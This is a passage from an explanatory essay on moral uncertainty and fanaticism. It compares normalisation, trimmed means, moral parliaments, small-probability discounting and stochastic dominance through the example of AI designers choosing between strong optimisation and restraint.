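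With variance normalisation, Forethought found the two policies nearly level, with the safety-focused one just ahead. But the result depends on how likely each outcome was to begin with. If all four were equally likely, the upside-focused policy would win by about 0.46 to 0.35. If the worst future had a probability of only 0.1% and the others were equally likely, the safety-focused policy would win by about 0.63 to −0.17. Making the worst future rarer reduces the spread of values on the account with only an upper limit. Variance normalisation then scales up that account's values, which gives more weight to the 10% risk in the upside-focused policy.

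### Should unbounded accounts count for more?

Forethought suggests that the difference between extinction and the best future should count for more on the unbounded account than on the other two. One reason is that range rules, which fix the gap between the best and worst futures on each account, respond strangely to discoveries. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than anyone had thought. On an unbounded account, this made the best and worst futures correspondingly more extreme. To keep the gap fixed, a range rule would have to shrink everything else on that account, so the discovery would have the absurd effect of cutting the weight of saving a village from a flood to less than a billionth of what it was. The methods that Forethought finds more plausible, variance and pairwise comparison, both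 make the best future count for more on the unbounded account.

Limiting value may not change this much. If the limit applies to the whole universe, most of which people will never affect, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually levels off is nearly straight, so the account works in practice as if it had no limit.

One reason to resist the suggestion is that pairwise comparison has the opposite problem in the telescope example. If we fix the scale by stakes of a familiar size, the discovery makes the best future over a billion times more important on the unbounded account and hardly changes its importance on an account with a low limit. A credence in the unbounded account that was too small to matter in 1910 could then have determined the result by 1930. Another reason is that the unbounded account has an unattractive consequence. On the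 figures in the table, a gamble between the best future and extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia if the chance of the best future is above 1 in 10,000. Forethought concedes that such accounts "can seem fanatical", and it draws no strong conclusions from comparisons it calls very thorny.

Supporters of restraint have another reason to be careful with this suggestion, because giving the unbounded account more weight doesn't always favour caution. In the pairwise comparison, it favours the policy with a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

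### Giving every account an equal say

If there is no fact about how the stakes on two accounts compare, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend aiming for **equal say**, where accounts with equal credence have equal influence. They accept that we owe fairness to people, not theories, so they don't offer this as a way of discovering true comparisons.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation for comparing stakes across accounts, but it can give one account far too much influence. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism with limits, on which the worst possible act forces 10 billion people to live in agony, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. Range normalisation makes a single lie as bad as those 10 billion lives of agony. Sophie then mustn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism is only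 0.000001%. Variance normalisation reduces the problem. An absolutist puts nearly every act at one of two extremes, so the theory's variance is large relative to its range, and equalising variance shrinks its stakes. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord report proofs that only variance normalisation gives accounts equal influence, under two different definitions of influence.

The designers have only two options, so equalising the spread makes the gap between strong optimisation and restraint the same size on both accounts. Restraint is then the better option only if their credence in the essential account is above 50%, up from 20% without equalising. That threshold stays the same even if strong optimisation is worth −1,000,000 on the essential account.

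Now suppose the designers could also switch the system off, which is worth 0 on both accounts. Including this option changes the spread. On the replaceable account, the difference between 1 and 0.8 becomes small relative to the spread, and the break-even credence falls to about 18%. At a credence of 30%, the recommendation changes from strong optimisation to restraint because of an option that no one would choose. One could avoid this by considering all possible options instead of the available ones, but then someone has to decide how much weight each gets.

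Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects to giving outlooks an equal say. He imagines someone who is equally confident in Peter Singer's very demanding view of what we owe to people in poverty and in Dudeism, a religion that teaches people to take it easy and is modelled on a character in the film *The Big Lebowski*. Intuitively, this person should put helping the poor far ahead of taking it easy, because far more is at stake if Singer is right. Normalisation gives the two outlooks an equal say, so it prevents fanaticism here only by ignoring a difference in stakes that seems real.

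### Looking for a solution elsewhere

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss fanaticism using the case of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that slightly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and 1% confident in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he maximises expected choiceworthiness, any credence in absolutism above zero means he mustn't lie. They refuse to set that credence to zero, since Doug can imagine evidence that would support absolutism. They also point out that he should give some credence to a view on which *failing* to save the ten is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely wrong, so he can't choose between them by maximising expected choiceworthiness.

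Their main reply is that uncertainty about ordinary facts raises the same problem, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. They admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution.

They also suggest that a lie might be just as bad on utilitarianism as on absolutism, with the two theories differing on how good it is to save a life. On utilitarianism, saving ten lives would then matter even more than not lying. On their figures, Doug should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least a 99th of his credence in absolutism. That verdict is sensible, but the way he reaches it is worrying. A credence of about 1 in 10,000 in an inflated utilitarianism outweighs his 1% credence in absolutism, while his 99% confidence in utilitarianism as most people understand it makes no difference.

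The designers would face a similar problem if they averaged over possible scales. Suppose their credence in the essential account is 1%, so restraint needs a multiplier of about 25 to win. They give a 95% chance to the right multiplier being 1 and a 5% chance to it being 1,000. The average is about 51, so restraint wins because of a scale they think is probably wrong. Baker argues that such possibilities are hard to dismiss, because any moral theory has *amplified* versions that give the same verdicts for the same reasons but multiply the stakes. We can't choose between these versions by asking which is simpler or explains more.

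Baker also doubts that a limit can be borrowed from decision theory without problems. A scale that levels off at 100 would stop a theory with 0.001% credence from dominating just because its stakes are a million. But on that scale, stakes of 100,000 and 10,000 both come out at about 100. An agent with 49% credence in a theory with the larger stakes and 51% in one with the smaller stakes would therefore follow the theory with the smaller stakes, despite the tenfold difference.

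### Trimmed means and medians

We can also keep the figures and change how we combine them. A trimmed mean removes the most extreme values before averaging, as some sports do with judges' scores. Szabo and colleagues adapt this to moral uncertainty. Unlike ordinary trimming, their version drops an account only if its entire credence fits within the share that may be trimmed, and it doesn't rescale the remaining credences. They also propose using the median, the middle value once each account is weighted by its credence. The table applies these rules to the designers' original example, at a credence of 30%.

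| Rule | Strong optimisation | Restraint | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.70 | 0.80 | Restraint |
| Ordinary trimming, 10% from each end | 0.75 | 0.80 | Restraint |
| Ordinary trimming, 20% from each end | 0.83 | 0.80 | Strong optimisation |
| Szabo and colleagues, up to 10% or 20% | 0.70 | 0.80 | Restraint |
| Szabo and colleagues, up to 30% | 0.70 | 0.56 | Strong optimisation |
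| Median | 1.00 | 0.80 | Strong optimisation |

For strong optimisation, 30% of the credence is on a value of 0 and 70% on a value of 1. Ordinary trimming of 10% from each end leaves 20% on 0 and 60% on 1, for an average of 0.75. The winner changes when trimming removes about 17% from each end. Under the other version, the essential account keeps all its influence until the permitted share reaches 30%, then loses it all at once.

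The version that drops whole accounts is also sensitive to how people count accounts. Suppose they divide the essential account into three slightly different ones, each with a credence of 10% and each giving the figures in the example. Their total confidence that the value is essential hasn't changed, but with a permitted share of 20%, the rule now drops two of the three accounts. Strong optimisation still scores 0.70, but restraint scores at most 0.64 and loses.

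The median can't be fanatical, because an account with less than half the credence can never dominate it. For the same reason, a 30% chance of losing everything has no effect on it, and neither would a 49% chance of something a million times worse. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem a serious drawback, and suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise. This reduces the problem, but with 20% trimming, a 19% credence in a catastrophe still has no effect, however bad the catastrophe.

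Under these rules, the choice also depends on why the designers are unsure. If they agree about what matters but don't know whether people need some nutrient, they have only one account to consider. They calculate its expected value in the usual way, and restraint scores 0.8 against 0.7 for strong optimisation. If they know all the facts but are unsure which account is right, strong optimisation is the better choice under the median rule, even though the table of outcomes and the 30% are the same. In practice, designers may not be able to say how much of their doubt is of each kind.

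### A parliament of accounts

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a bargaining proposal by Bostrom. In an imaginary parliament, each account of value has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions.

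Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to the view that pigs matter but clams don't, 10% to the view that all animals matter, and 20% to the view that eating pork is forbidden. Pork pie is the best choice on the view she finds most likely, while linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, which few of them rank first but none strongly opposes.

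The designers' parliament would have 70 delegates for the replaceable account and 30 for the essential one. If they can vote only on the two original designs, no compromise is possible, and strong optimisation wins by 70 votes to 30. Suppose a third design reserves 5% of the resources for the omitted value and is worth 0.95 on the replaceable account. On the essential account it is worth about 0.44, if the elasticity of substitution is 1. A lottery between the original designs would be worth 0.94 to the 70 delegates and 0.24 to the 30, so both groups prefer the third design. The third design's expected value is about 0.80, almost the same as restraint's.

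The 70 delegates would give up at most 0.06, because the lottery exposes them to only a 30% chance of losing 0.2. If the essential account had one delegate in a hundred, the other 99 would give up at most 0.002. The parliament avoids fanaticism because raising the stakes on the essential account doesn't change these limits, but unlike the median, it can still give a minority something.

Whether such compromises exist depends on what the minority wants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about bargaining between real groups, argues that a small fraction of all resources could secure a future that is nearly ideal by the standards of some accounts. It also warns that a majority could ban things a minority values highly, and that groups might threaten to create what others find terrible. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats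 could destroy most of the value of the future. Delegates for an omitted value have a more basic problem, since they may not know what to ask for.

Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament can be inconsistent. With three equally likely accounts, two thirds of the delegates might prefer design A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If the delegates take decisions one at a time, they can also end up with a series of choices that they all think is worse than another available series, because they can't trade a vote on a minor question for a vote on a major one later. They could avoid this by settling every decision at once, but in practice nobody could work out what they would agree to.

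## Ignoring small probabilities

Trimmed means and parliaments limit the influence of accounts of value that people give little credence. A blunter method, **probability discounting**, is to ignore any possibility that is unlikely enough, however much is at stake. People can apply it to doubts about facts as well as values.

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small probabilities in the eighteenth century to solve his own puzzle, the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, and the list of prizes never ends, so anyone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play. Bernoulli answered that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (quoted in Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*).

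### How discounting works

Kosonen calls the simplest version naive discounting. It has four steps.

1. Choose a threshold.
2. List the possible outcomes of an option, and cross out every outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Calculate the expected value as usual.

If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, only the first thirteen prizes in the St. Petersburg game remain after step 2. The probability that the first heads comes on the thirteenth flip is 1 in 8,192, which is above the threshold, and the probability that it comes on the fourteenth is 1 in 16,384, which is below it. The game is then worth about $13.

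Suppose some designers have a credence of 1 in 20,000 that an omitted value is essential, and think that losing it would leave the world a million units below zero. Without discounting, strong optimisation has an expected value of about −49, well below the 0.8 for restraint. If the designers apply the same threshold, they ignore the bad outcome, and the value of strong optimisation rises to 1, which is higher than that of restraint.

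### Where to put the threshold

The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon based a threshold for ignoring small probabilities on people's attitude to death. He explained it in a 1777 work, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. Buffon's mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a 56-year-old man would live through the next day. A healthy man of that age doesn't worry about dying before tomorrow, so Buffon concluded that nobody should worry about anything with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less.

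The Marquis de Condorcet made a similar argument. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019), a recent defence of discounting, sets a far lower threshold. The table gives all three thresholds, with Condorcet's and Monton's as reported by Kosonen.

| | Threshold | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much likelier a 47-year-old man is than a 37-year-old to die within a day |
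| Monton | Between 1 in 1.1 quadrillion and 1 in 2.3 quadrillion | A willingness to ignore fifty or more tails in a row |

A credence of 30% is 3,000 times Buffon's threshold, and a credence of 1% is 100 times it. The least worried of the three design teams gave four probabilities that multiplied to 0.03%, which is still three times Buffon's threshold. Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, which is below all three thresholds.

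None of these figures has much authority. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wrote to Buffon that most people who die on a given day are already ill, so the risk a healthy man ignores is nearer 1 in 100,000. Buffon replied that the difference didn't matter for his main conclusions. He also considered an objection: a man who receives a friend's money for safekeeping will write a note about it the same day, so he seems to think sudden death is worth planning for. Buffon answered that people often do more for others than for themselves, and that the man writes the note out of honesty, not fear. AI designers are looking after other people's values too, so Buffon's threshold may be too high for them even if it suited him.

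Monton accepts that people may, within reason, set different thresholds. Kosonen thinks this makes more sense for personal preferences than for ethics, and a company whose system affects everybody can hardly treat the threshold as a matter of taste.

She also reports the complaint that any threshold will either allow some objectionable choices or rule out some acceptable ones. If Pascal had thought there was a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger was honest, Monton's threshold wouldn't have stopped him from paying. The promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days would have had an expected value of 1,000 happy days, so he would have handed over his wallet. Making the threshold vague might weaken the complaint, but Pascal would still be foolish to pay at a probability clearly above it.

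Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* suggests a less arbitrary basis for ignoring small probabilities: people know probabilities only to a limited precision. Someone who can't tell one in a billion from zero might reasonably call it zero. But the essay treats imprecision as uncertainty about which exact probability is right, which isn't automatically a reason to use the lower figure. If the true probability is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a trillion, the overall probability is about one in 2 million.

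### Ten thousand candidates

People who worry that they have forgotten something rarely have just one thing in mind. Suppose the designers list 10,000 things that their objective may have omitted. They think that at most one is essential, and they give each a 0.00003 probability of being essential. The probability that something on the list is essential is then 30%.

Each candidate's probability is below Buffon's threshold. If the designers treat each candidate as a separate possibility, they cross out all 10,000, and step 3 rescales the remaining 70% to 100%. Strong optimisation then scores 1 and beats restraint, even though the designers still believe there is a 30% chance that it will destroy something essential.

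Condorcet's threshold would keep all 10,000 candidates. But it would fail in the same way if the designers spread the 30% evenly over more than about 43,000 candidates, and Monton's would fail if they spread it over hundreds of trillions. A designer who wanted to ignore the danger could therefore do so by dividing it into more candidates.

The same thing happens in cases that don't involve values. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If the top prize is $20,000, each result has a probability of 1 in 20,002, about half of Buffon's threshold. The game pays nearly $10,000 on average and costs the player a dollar at worst, yet naive discounting ignores every result, leaving none from which to calculate the game's value.

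One reply is to count outcomes as the same if nobody would prefer one to the other. This works if all 10,000 losses are exactly equally bad, because they then form a single outcome with a probability of 30%. But if losing beauty is slightly worse than losing friendship, and losing friendship is slightly worse than losing the next thing on the list, they count as separate outcomes again, each improbable enough to ignore. It would be very strange if a 30% risk mattered only when the possible losses were exactly equally bad.

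The post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes combining neighbouring outcomes before discounting them. This helps, but somebody has to decide how large to make the groups. In the designers' case, three candidates have a combined probability of 0.00009, which is below Buffon's threshold, while four have 0.00012, which is above it. The choice between strong optimisation and restraint would depend on whether the designers grouped their candidates in threes or fours.

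**Tail discounting** avoids the problem by ignoring extreme outcomes instead of improbable ones. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) developed it in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* to repair the usual view. The designers arrange an option's outcomes from worst to best and cut a small share of the probability, such as 1 in 10,000, from each end. They compare options by the expected value of the rest and use the ends only to break ties.

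In the example, the cut at the bad end removes about three of the 10,000 candidates, which leaves strong optimisation worth about 0.7, so restraint is the better choice. In Pruss's game, the cut removes about two results from each end and the average payout doesn't change. Since only the order and the total probability of the outcomes matter, describing them in more detail has no effect. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that rules for ignoring improbable *states* of the world always depend on how people divide the states up. That is a good reason to prefer tail discounting to such rules.

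### One journey or a lifetime of driving

A risk can also fall below a threshold when people consider one choice at a time, such as crossing a road once without looking. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses the example of seatbelts to argue for judging the whole policy instead of a single journey.

Kosonen reports that Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem of this kind in 2016, about choices that people make over time. Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who thinks discounting is permissible but not compulsory, replied that people should evaluate sufficiently similar choices together. This is sensible for seatbelts, where the same driver makes every choice, but harder to apply when different people make the choices.

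In one of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and there are many defence systems that each cost a little to use and have a tiny chance of stopping it. With 50,000 independent systems that each have a 1-in-20,000 chance of success, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time. But if every operator applies Buffon's threshold to their own system, nobody fires. The operators could avoid this by applying the threshold to their combined chance of success. Then an operator should fire if there are 49,999 others but not if theirs is the only system, even though their own chance of hitting the asteroid is the same in both cases. Kosonen counts this dependence on what others are doing as a drawback of the solution.

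AI companies could face a similar problem. Suppose 10,000 teams build systems with different objectives, and each system has an independent 0.00003 chance of destroying something essential. The chance that at least one does so is about 26%, even though each team's own risk is below Buffon's threshold. The risk builds up only because the objectives differ, so a team needs to know how correlated its risk is with the other teams' risks before dismissing it as negligible.

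According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of Kosonen's work, she thinks that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, which she describes as a conservative estimate and not negligible. Even though this is a collective effort, the figure is above Condorcet's threshold for ignoring small probabilities but below Buffon's.

### Preferring the worse option

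Naive discounting ignores outcomes with very small probabilities, even when such an outcome is what makes one option better than another. Suppose one lottery ticket gives a tiny chance of $1,000,000 and another can never win anything. Naive discounting treats the two tickets as equally good.

Adding a tie-breaker solves that case, but Kosonen shows that it isn't enough. She uses a threshold of 3% to keep the arithmetic simple. The table's columns are four possible states of the world with their probabilities, and its rows are two lotteries.

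| | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Lottery B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Lottery B pays at least as much as lottery A in every state, and more in one. The $100 prize has a probability of 1% in A and 2% in B, so naive discounting ignores it in both. A then has a 50% chance of $10 out of the remaining 99%, so it is worth about $5.05. B has a 49% chance of $10 out of the remaining 98%, so it is worth $5. Because the values aren't tied, the tie-breaker doesn't apply, and the rule ranks A above B.

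Ignoring improbable states avoids that result but can make preferences circular. Kosonen imagines a machine that picks a number from 1 to 100, and a rule that ignores states with less than a 2% chance. Prospect A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise. A beats B, because a 2% chance is just large enough to count. B beats C, because C pays more only on a 1, which has a 1% chance. But C beats A. Comparing those two means treating a 1 and a 2 as separate states, so the rule ignores both, and on every other number C pays $1 and A pays nothing.

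Tail discounting gives the right answer about the lotteries in the table. Cutting 3% from each end leaves both with a 48% chance of $10 and a 46% chance of nothing. This makes them tie, and the tie is broken in favor of B because it has the better extreme outcomes.

But tail discounting can become fanatical when there are other risks in the background. Suppose that, whichever design the company chooses, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of some catastrophe worse than anything the AI system could cause. With Buffon's threshold, tail discounting then ignores that catastrophe and nothing else at the bad end. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance that strong optimisation destroys an essential value now counts in full, and a loss of more than about 200 trillion units is enough to make restraint the better choice. So the designers' worry about an unrelated risk can change which design is better, even though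 the AI system is no more dangerous than before.

Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to drop. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure, including tail discounting, either gives verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or leads to circular preferences. He also argues that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

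The de minimis principle, which is related to discounting, lets regulators disregard a small enough risk. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson argued against it in 2020, and Kosonen cites their discussion of similar cases in which the principle fails to favour the better option.

### Paying to ignore the evidence

Kosonen thinks money pumps are perhaps the hardest problem for every version of discounting. A money pump is a series of offers that leads people to pay for something they could have had for nothing. Discounting is vulnerable because someone can push any outcome's probability below the threshold by making the outcome depend on an earlier, unlikely event.

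For example, suppose designers plan to use strong optimisation, but a study of human values will finish before they switch the system on. The study has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding something worrying. If it does, their credence that the omitted value is essential will be 1%, and otherwise it will be zero. Losing the value would leave the world 999 units below zero.

If the study finds something worrying, the designers will see that 1% is far above Buffon's threshold and change to restraint. But today they ignore the chance that the study finds something worrying *and* the value is essential, because it is only 1 in 100,000. Changing to restraint therefore looks to them now like a pointless sacrifice of 0.2, and they would give up 0.0001 for a contract that prevents them from changing. They could have kept strong optimisation without giving anything up, by not changing, so they have been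 pumped. Designers who maximised expected value would refuse the contract, because being able to respond to the study is worth about 0.01 to them.

Evaluating similar choices together doesn't help, as Kosonen points out about money pumps of this type. The designers make only one choice about the system, and the problem arises because they evaluate it at two different times. One solution she discusses is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. Resolute designers wouldn't need the contract, but they also wouldn't switch to restraint when their credence reached 1%. Whether they ignored a credence of 1% would then depend on how unlikely they once were to reach it.

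Defenders of discounting can answer that their rivals have the same trouble. Someone who maximises expected money and has a ticket for the St. Petersburg game will win a finite prize, whatever the outcome. A new ticket has infinite expected value, so they will then pay $100 to swap the prize for one. Knowing this beforehand, they will pay $50 not to receive the offer. Kosonen takes a version of this case as evidence that fanaticism is vulnerable too, and she finds the debate between fanatics and their opponents inconclusive. However, people can avoid this money pump by putting a limit on value, which doesn't make them pay to ignore a study.

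### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas argue that some discomfort is unavoidable. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. This seems a good trade, since the prize is 10 times larger and the chance of getting it is only a thousandth lower. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies shortly afterwards.

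Anyone who thinks about these trades has to accept at least one of three things:

- **Recklessness.** It is better to have a minute chance of a vast prize than a very good prize for certain. This is fanaticism under another name.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first.

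Discounting small probabilities is a form of timidity. With Buffon's threshold, the dying person accepts 9,205 trades and refuses the next because it would take the probability just below 1 in 10,000. It is odd to object so strongly to that trade after accepting thousands on exactly the same terms. It is also odd to accept so many, since the person has by then exchanged a certain year of life for a gamble with a 99.99% chance of immediate death, which is almost as reckless as what the threshold was supposed to prevent.

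The designers face the same trilemma about losses. They can start with the certain loss of 0.2 from restraint and repeatedly make the loss 10 times as large but very slightly less likely. If every step makes things worse, a one-in-10²¹ chance of a vast loss is worse than giving up 0.2 for certain. If they stop at a threshold, at some point they would accept a loss a trillion times as large to make it a thousandth less likely. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about losses.

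A limit on value is another form of timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which it does worse than tail discounting. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life are nearly as good as life can get. One gamble gives those years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. With a limit on value, the extra years add almost nothing, so the extra hour of misery can make the second gamble worse. Tail discounting avoids this problem with coin tosses because it affects only results near the ends of the distribution. But Beckstead and Thomas find that it still has strange implications for probabilities close to the threshold, and the background catastrophe example shows that it can also have them for probabilities far below the threshold.

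Some recent work seeks a middle position. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that nobody can reject fanaticism in every case without giving up one of three very plausible principles: a ban on circular preferences, a minimal rule about preferring better prospects, and the claim that any outcome could be made better or worse. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should have incomplete preferences, so that in extreme cases they rank neither option above the other. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), he argues that rational people may differ in how they respond to extreme risks, but that in real circumstances they must very often rank options by expected value and sometimes give great weight to probabilities that seem small. If he is right, designers have some freedom in how they treat a chance of one in a quadrillion, but this doesn't justify dismissing a chance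 of 1%.

### How thresholds change the break-even credence

The earlier formula put the break-even credence at 0.2/(1 + *L*), where *L* is how far below zero the loss goes. With tail discounting at a threshold *t*, and no worse catastrophe in the background, it becomes approximately

*p* = *t* + 0.2 / (1 + *L*).

| Loss below zero (*L*) | No discounting | Buffon's threshold | Monton's threshold |
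|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 2% | 2.01% | 2% |
| 999 | 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 5 million | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5 million |
| Grows without limit | Falls towards zero | Falls towards 1 in 10,000 | Falls towards about 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Designers with a credence of 30% who rely on a modest loss can ignore the dispute about discounting, because neither threshold changes their decision.

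A supporter who keeps raising *L* as the credence falls, however, loses that reply once the credence drops below the threshold. Buffon's threshold is 1 in 10,000, and Monton's is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. It is hard to imagine any research on human values that could justify a credence below Monton's, so his threshold would protect Pascal from his mugger but would hardly ever change a designer's mind.

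Discounting small probabilities also has no effect on large losses at ordinary probabilities. If the credence is 1% and the supposed loss is a million, restraint is the better choice under either threshold, and it would be even if the loss were a thousand times smaller. A critic who finds such a loss absurd has to dispute its size.

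## Stochastic dominance as a test

Every rule for ignoring small probabilities needs a threshold, and nobody has found a good way to set one. Stochastic dominance is a test that doesn't need a threshold. Option *A* dominates option *B* if Pr(*A* ≥ *x*) ≥ Pr(*B* ≥ *x*) for every level of value *x*, and Pr(*A* ≥ *x*) > Pr(*B* ≥ *x*) for some *x*, where Pr stands for probability.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) compares two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. One pays $1 on heads, and the other pays $2 on tails. The second isn't better in every outcome, since it pays nothing on heads. But it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2, so it stochastically dominates the first. Only someone who cared which side the coin landed on could have a reason to prefer the first. Hardly any decision theorist defends choosing a stochastically dominated option,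 even among those who reject expected value.

The next table applies the test to the designers' original example, at a credence of 30% that the omitted value is essential.

| Chance of a result of at least | Restraint | Strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 70% |
| 1 | 0% | 70% |

Restraint is more likely to achieve at least 0.8, but only strong optimisation can achieve 1, so neither design dominates. This is true at any credence above 0% and below 100%, because strong optimisation always carries some risk of ending up below 0.8. Making the loss worse doesn't change the result. On its own, the test permits both designs at a credence of 30% and at one in a quadrillion, so it can't distinguish a good argument for restraint from a Pascalian one.

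### Adding the rest of the world

Tarsney noticed that this changes once people account for their uncertainty about everything else. Someone who cares how much value the world contains cares about the total of what the present choice produces and what exists anyway. Nobody knows how much exists anyway. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty, and it can make one option dominate another even though neither does when only the choice's own results are compared.

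To see how, pick any total value for the world and call it the target. If the rest of the world falls short of the target by some amount, the designers' system has to make up the difference. The two designs then have different results in only two cases:

- The omitted value is essential, and the shortfall is between 0 and 0.8. Only restraint reaches the target.
- The omitted value is replaceable, and the shortfall is between 0.8 and 1. Only strong optimisation reaches it.

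Suppose the designers know so little about the rest of the world that they think all shortfalls between 0 and 1 are about equally likely. The relative chances of the two cases are then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so restraint is more likely to reach the target. If this holds for every target, restraint dominates. The difference of 0.1 is also the difference between the expected values of the two designs, 0.8 and 0.7. Dominance and expected value agree when the background is flat enough.

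In a Pascalian version of the choice, the credence that the value is essential is one in a million, and if it is, strong optimisation leaves the world at −999,999, a million units below its best result. Strong optimisation then has an expected value of 0, so restraint's advantage in expected value grows from 0.1 to 0.8. But that advantage comes from a case in which the value of the rest of the world could lie anywhere in a range a million units wide. If the designers are nearly certain of that value to within 10 units, most of the range is irrelevant. For any target, the probability that only restraint reaches it is at most one in a million, while for some targets the probability that only strong optimisation reaches it is around 2%. So restraint doesn't dominate, despite its larger advantage in expected value.

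### Tarsney's two conditions

Tarsney proved a sufficient condition and a necessary condition, both of which start from the options before the background is added. Let *D*(*x*) = Pr(*A* ≥ *x*) − Pr(*B* ≥ *x*) be the lead of option *A* over option *B* at level *x*.

On a graph of *D*(*x*), the ratio *r* is the area where *A* leads divided by the area where *B* leads. A sufficient condition for *A* to dominate *B* is that *r* is greater than the largest factor by which the background's probability density can change over a distance equal to the gap between the best and worst possible results.

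*A* dominates *B* only if *A*'s largest lead at any level, before blurring, is greater than *B*'s largest lead after the background has blurred *B*'s leads alone.

In the original example, the areas are the same 0.24 and 0.14, a ratio of about 1.71. The results range from 0 to 1, so restraint is sure to dominate if the density never changes by a factor of more than 1.71 over a distance of 1. Restraint's largest lead is 0.3, and strong optimisation leads by 0.7 over a stretch 0.2 wide. The necessary condition is therefore that 0.3 is greater than 0.7 times the chance that the background falls in the likeliest interval of width 0.2.

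Calculating this requires a specific distribution for the background. Tarsney uses the double-exponential distribution, which looks like two exponential curves placed back to back. Its density is highest in the middle and falls by a factor of about 2.72 for every distance *b* from there, so *b* measures its spread. Half of the probability lies within 0.69*b* of the middle.

With this background, the hardest targets for restraint are the very high ones, because strong optimisation has the better best result. The chance of reaching a very high target with a result of *v* is proportional to e^(*v*/*b*). Restraint is therefore ahead at those targets, and at all others, if

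e^(0.8/*b*) > 0.7 × e^(1/*b*) + 0.3.

When *b* is 0.5, the left side is 4.95 and the right side is 5.47, so restraint doesn't dominate. When *b* is 1, the left side is slightly larger, 2.23 against 2.20, so restraint dominates. The two sides are equal when *b* is about 0.875. The table compares the exact value with Tarsney's two general conditions for both versions of the choice.

| Spread of the background (*b*) | 30% chance of total loss | One-in-a-million chance of losing a million |
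|---|---|---|
| Restraint can't dominate below | 0.18 | 100,000 |
| Restraint starts to dominate at | 0.875 | about 201,400 |
| The sufficient condition holds above | 1.86 | about 621,000 |

The Pascalian version needs a background about 230,000 times as wide as the moderate one does. For any *b* between 0.9 and 200,000, the test requires restraint in the moderate version and leaves it optional in the Pascalian one. This separates the two in a principled way, because no one has to choose which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

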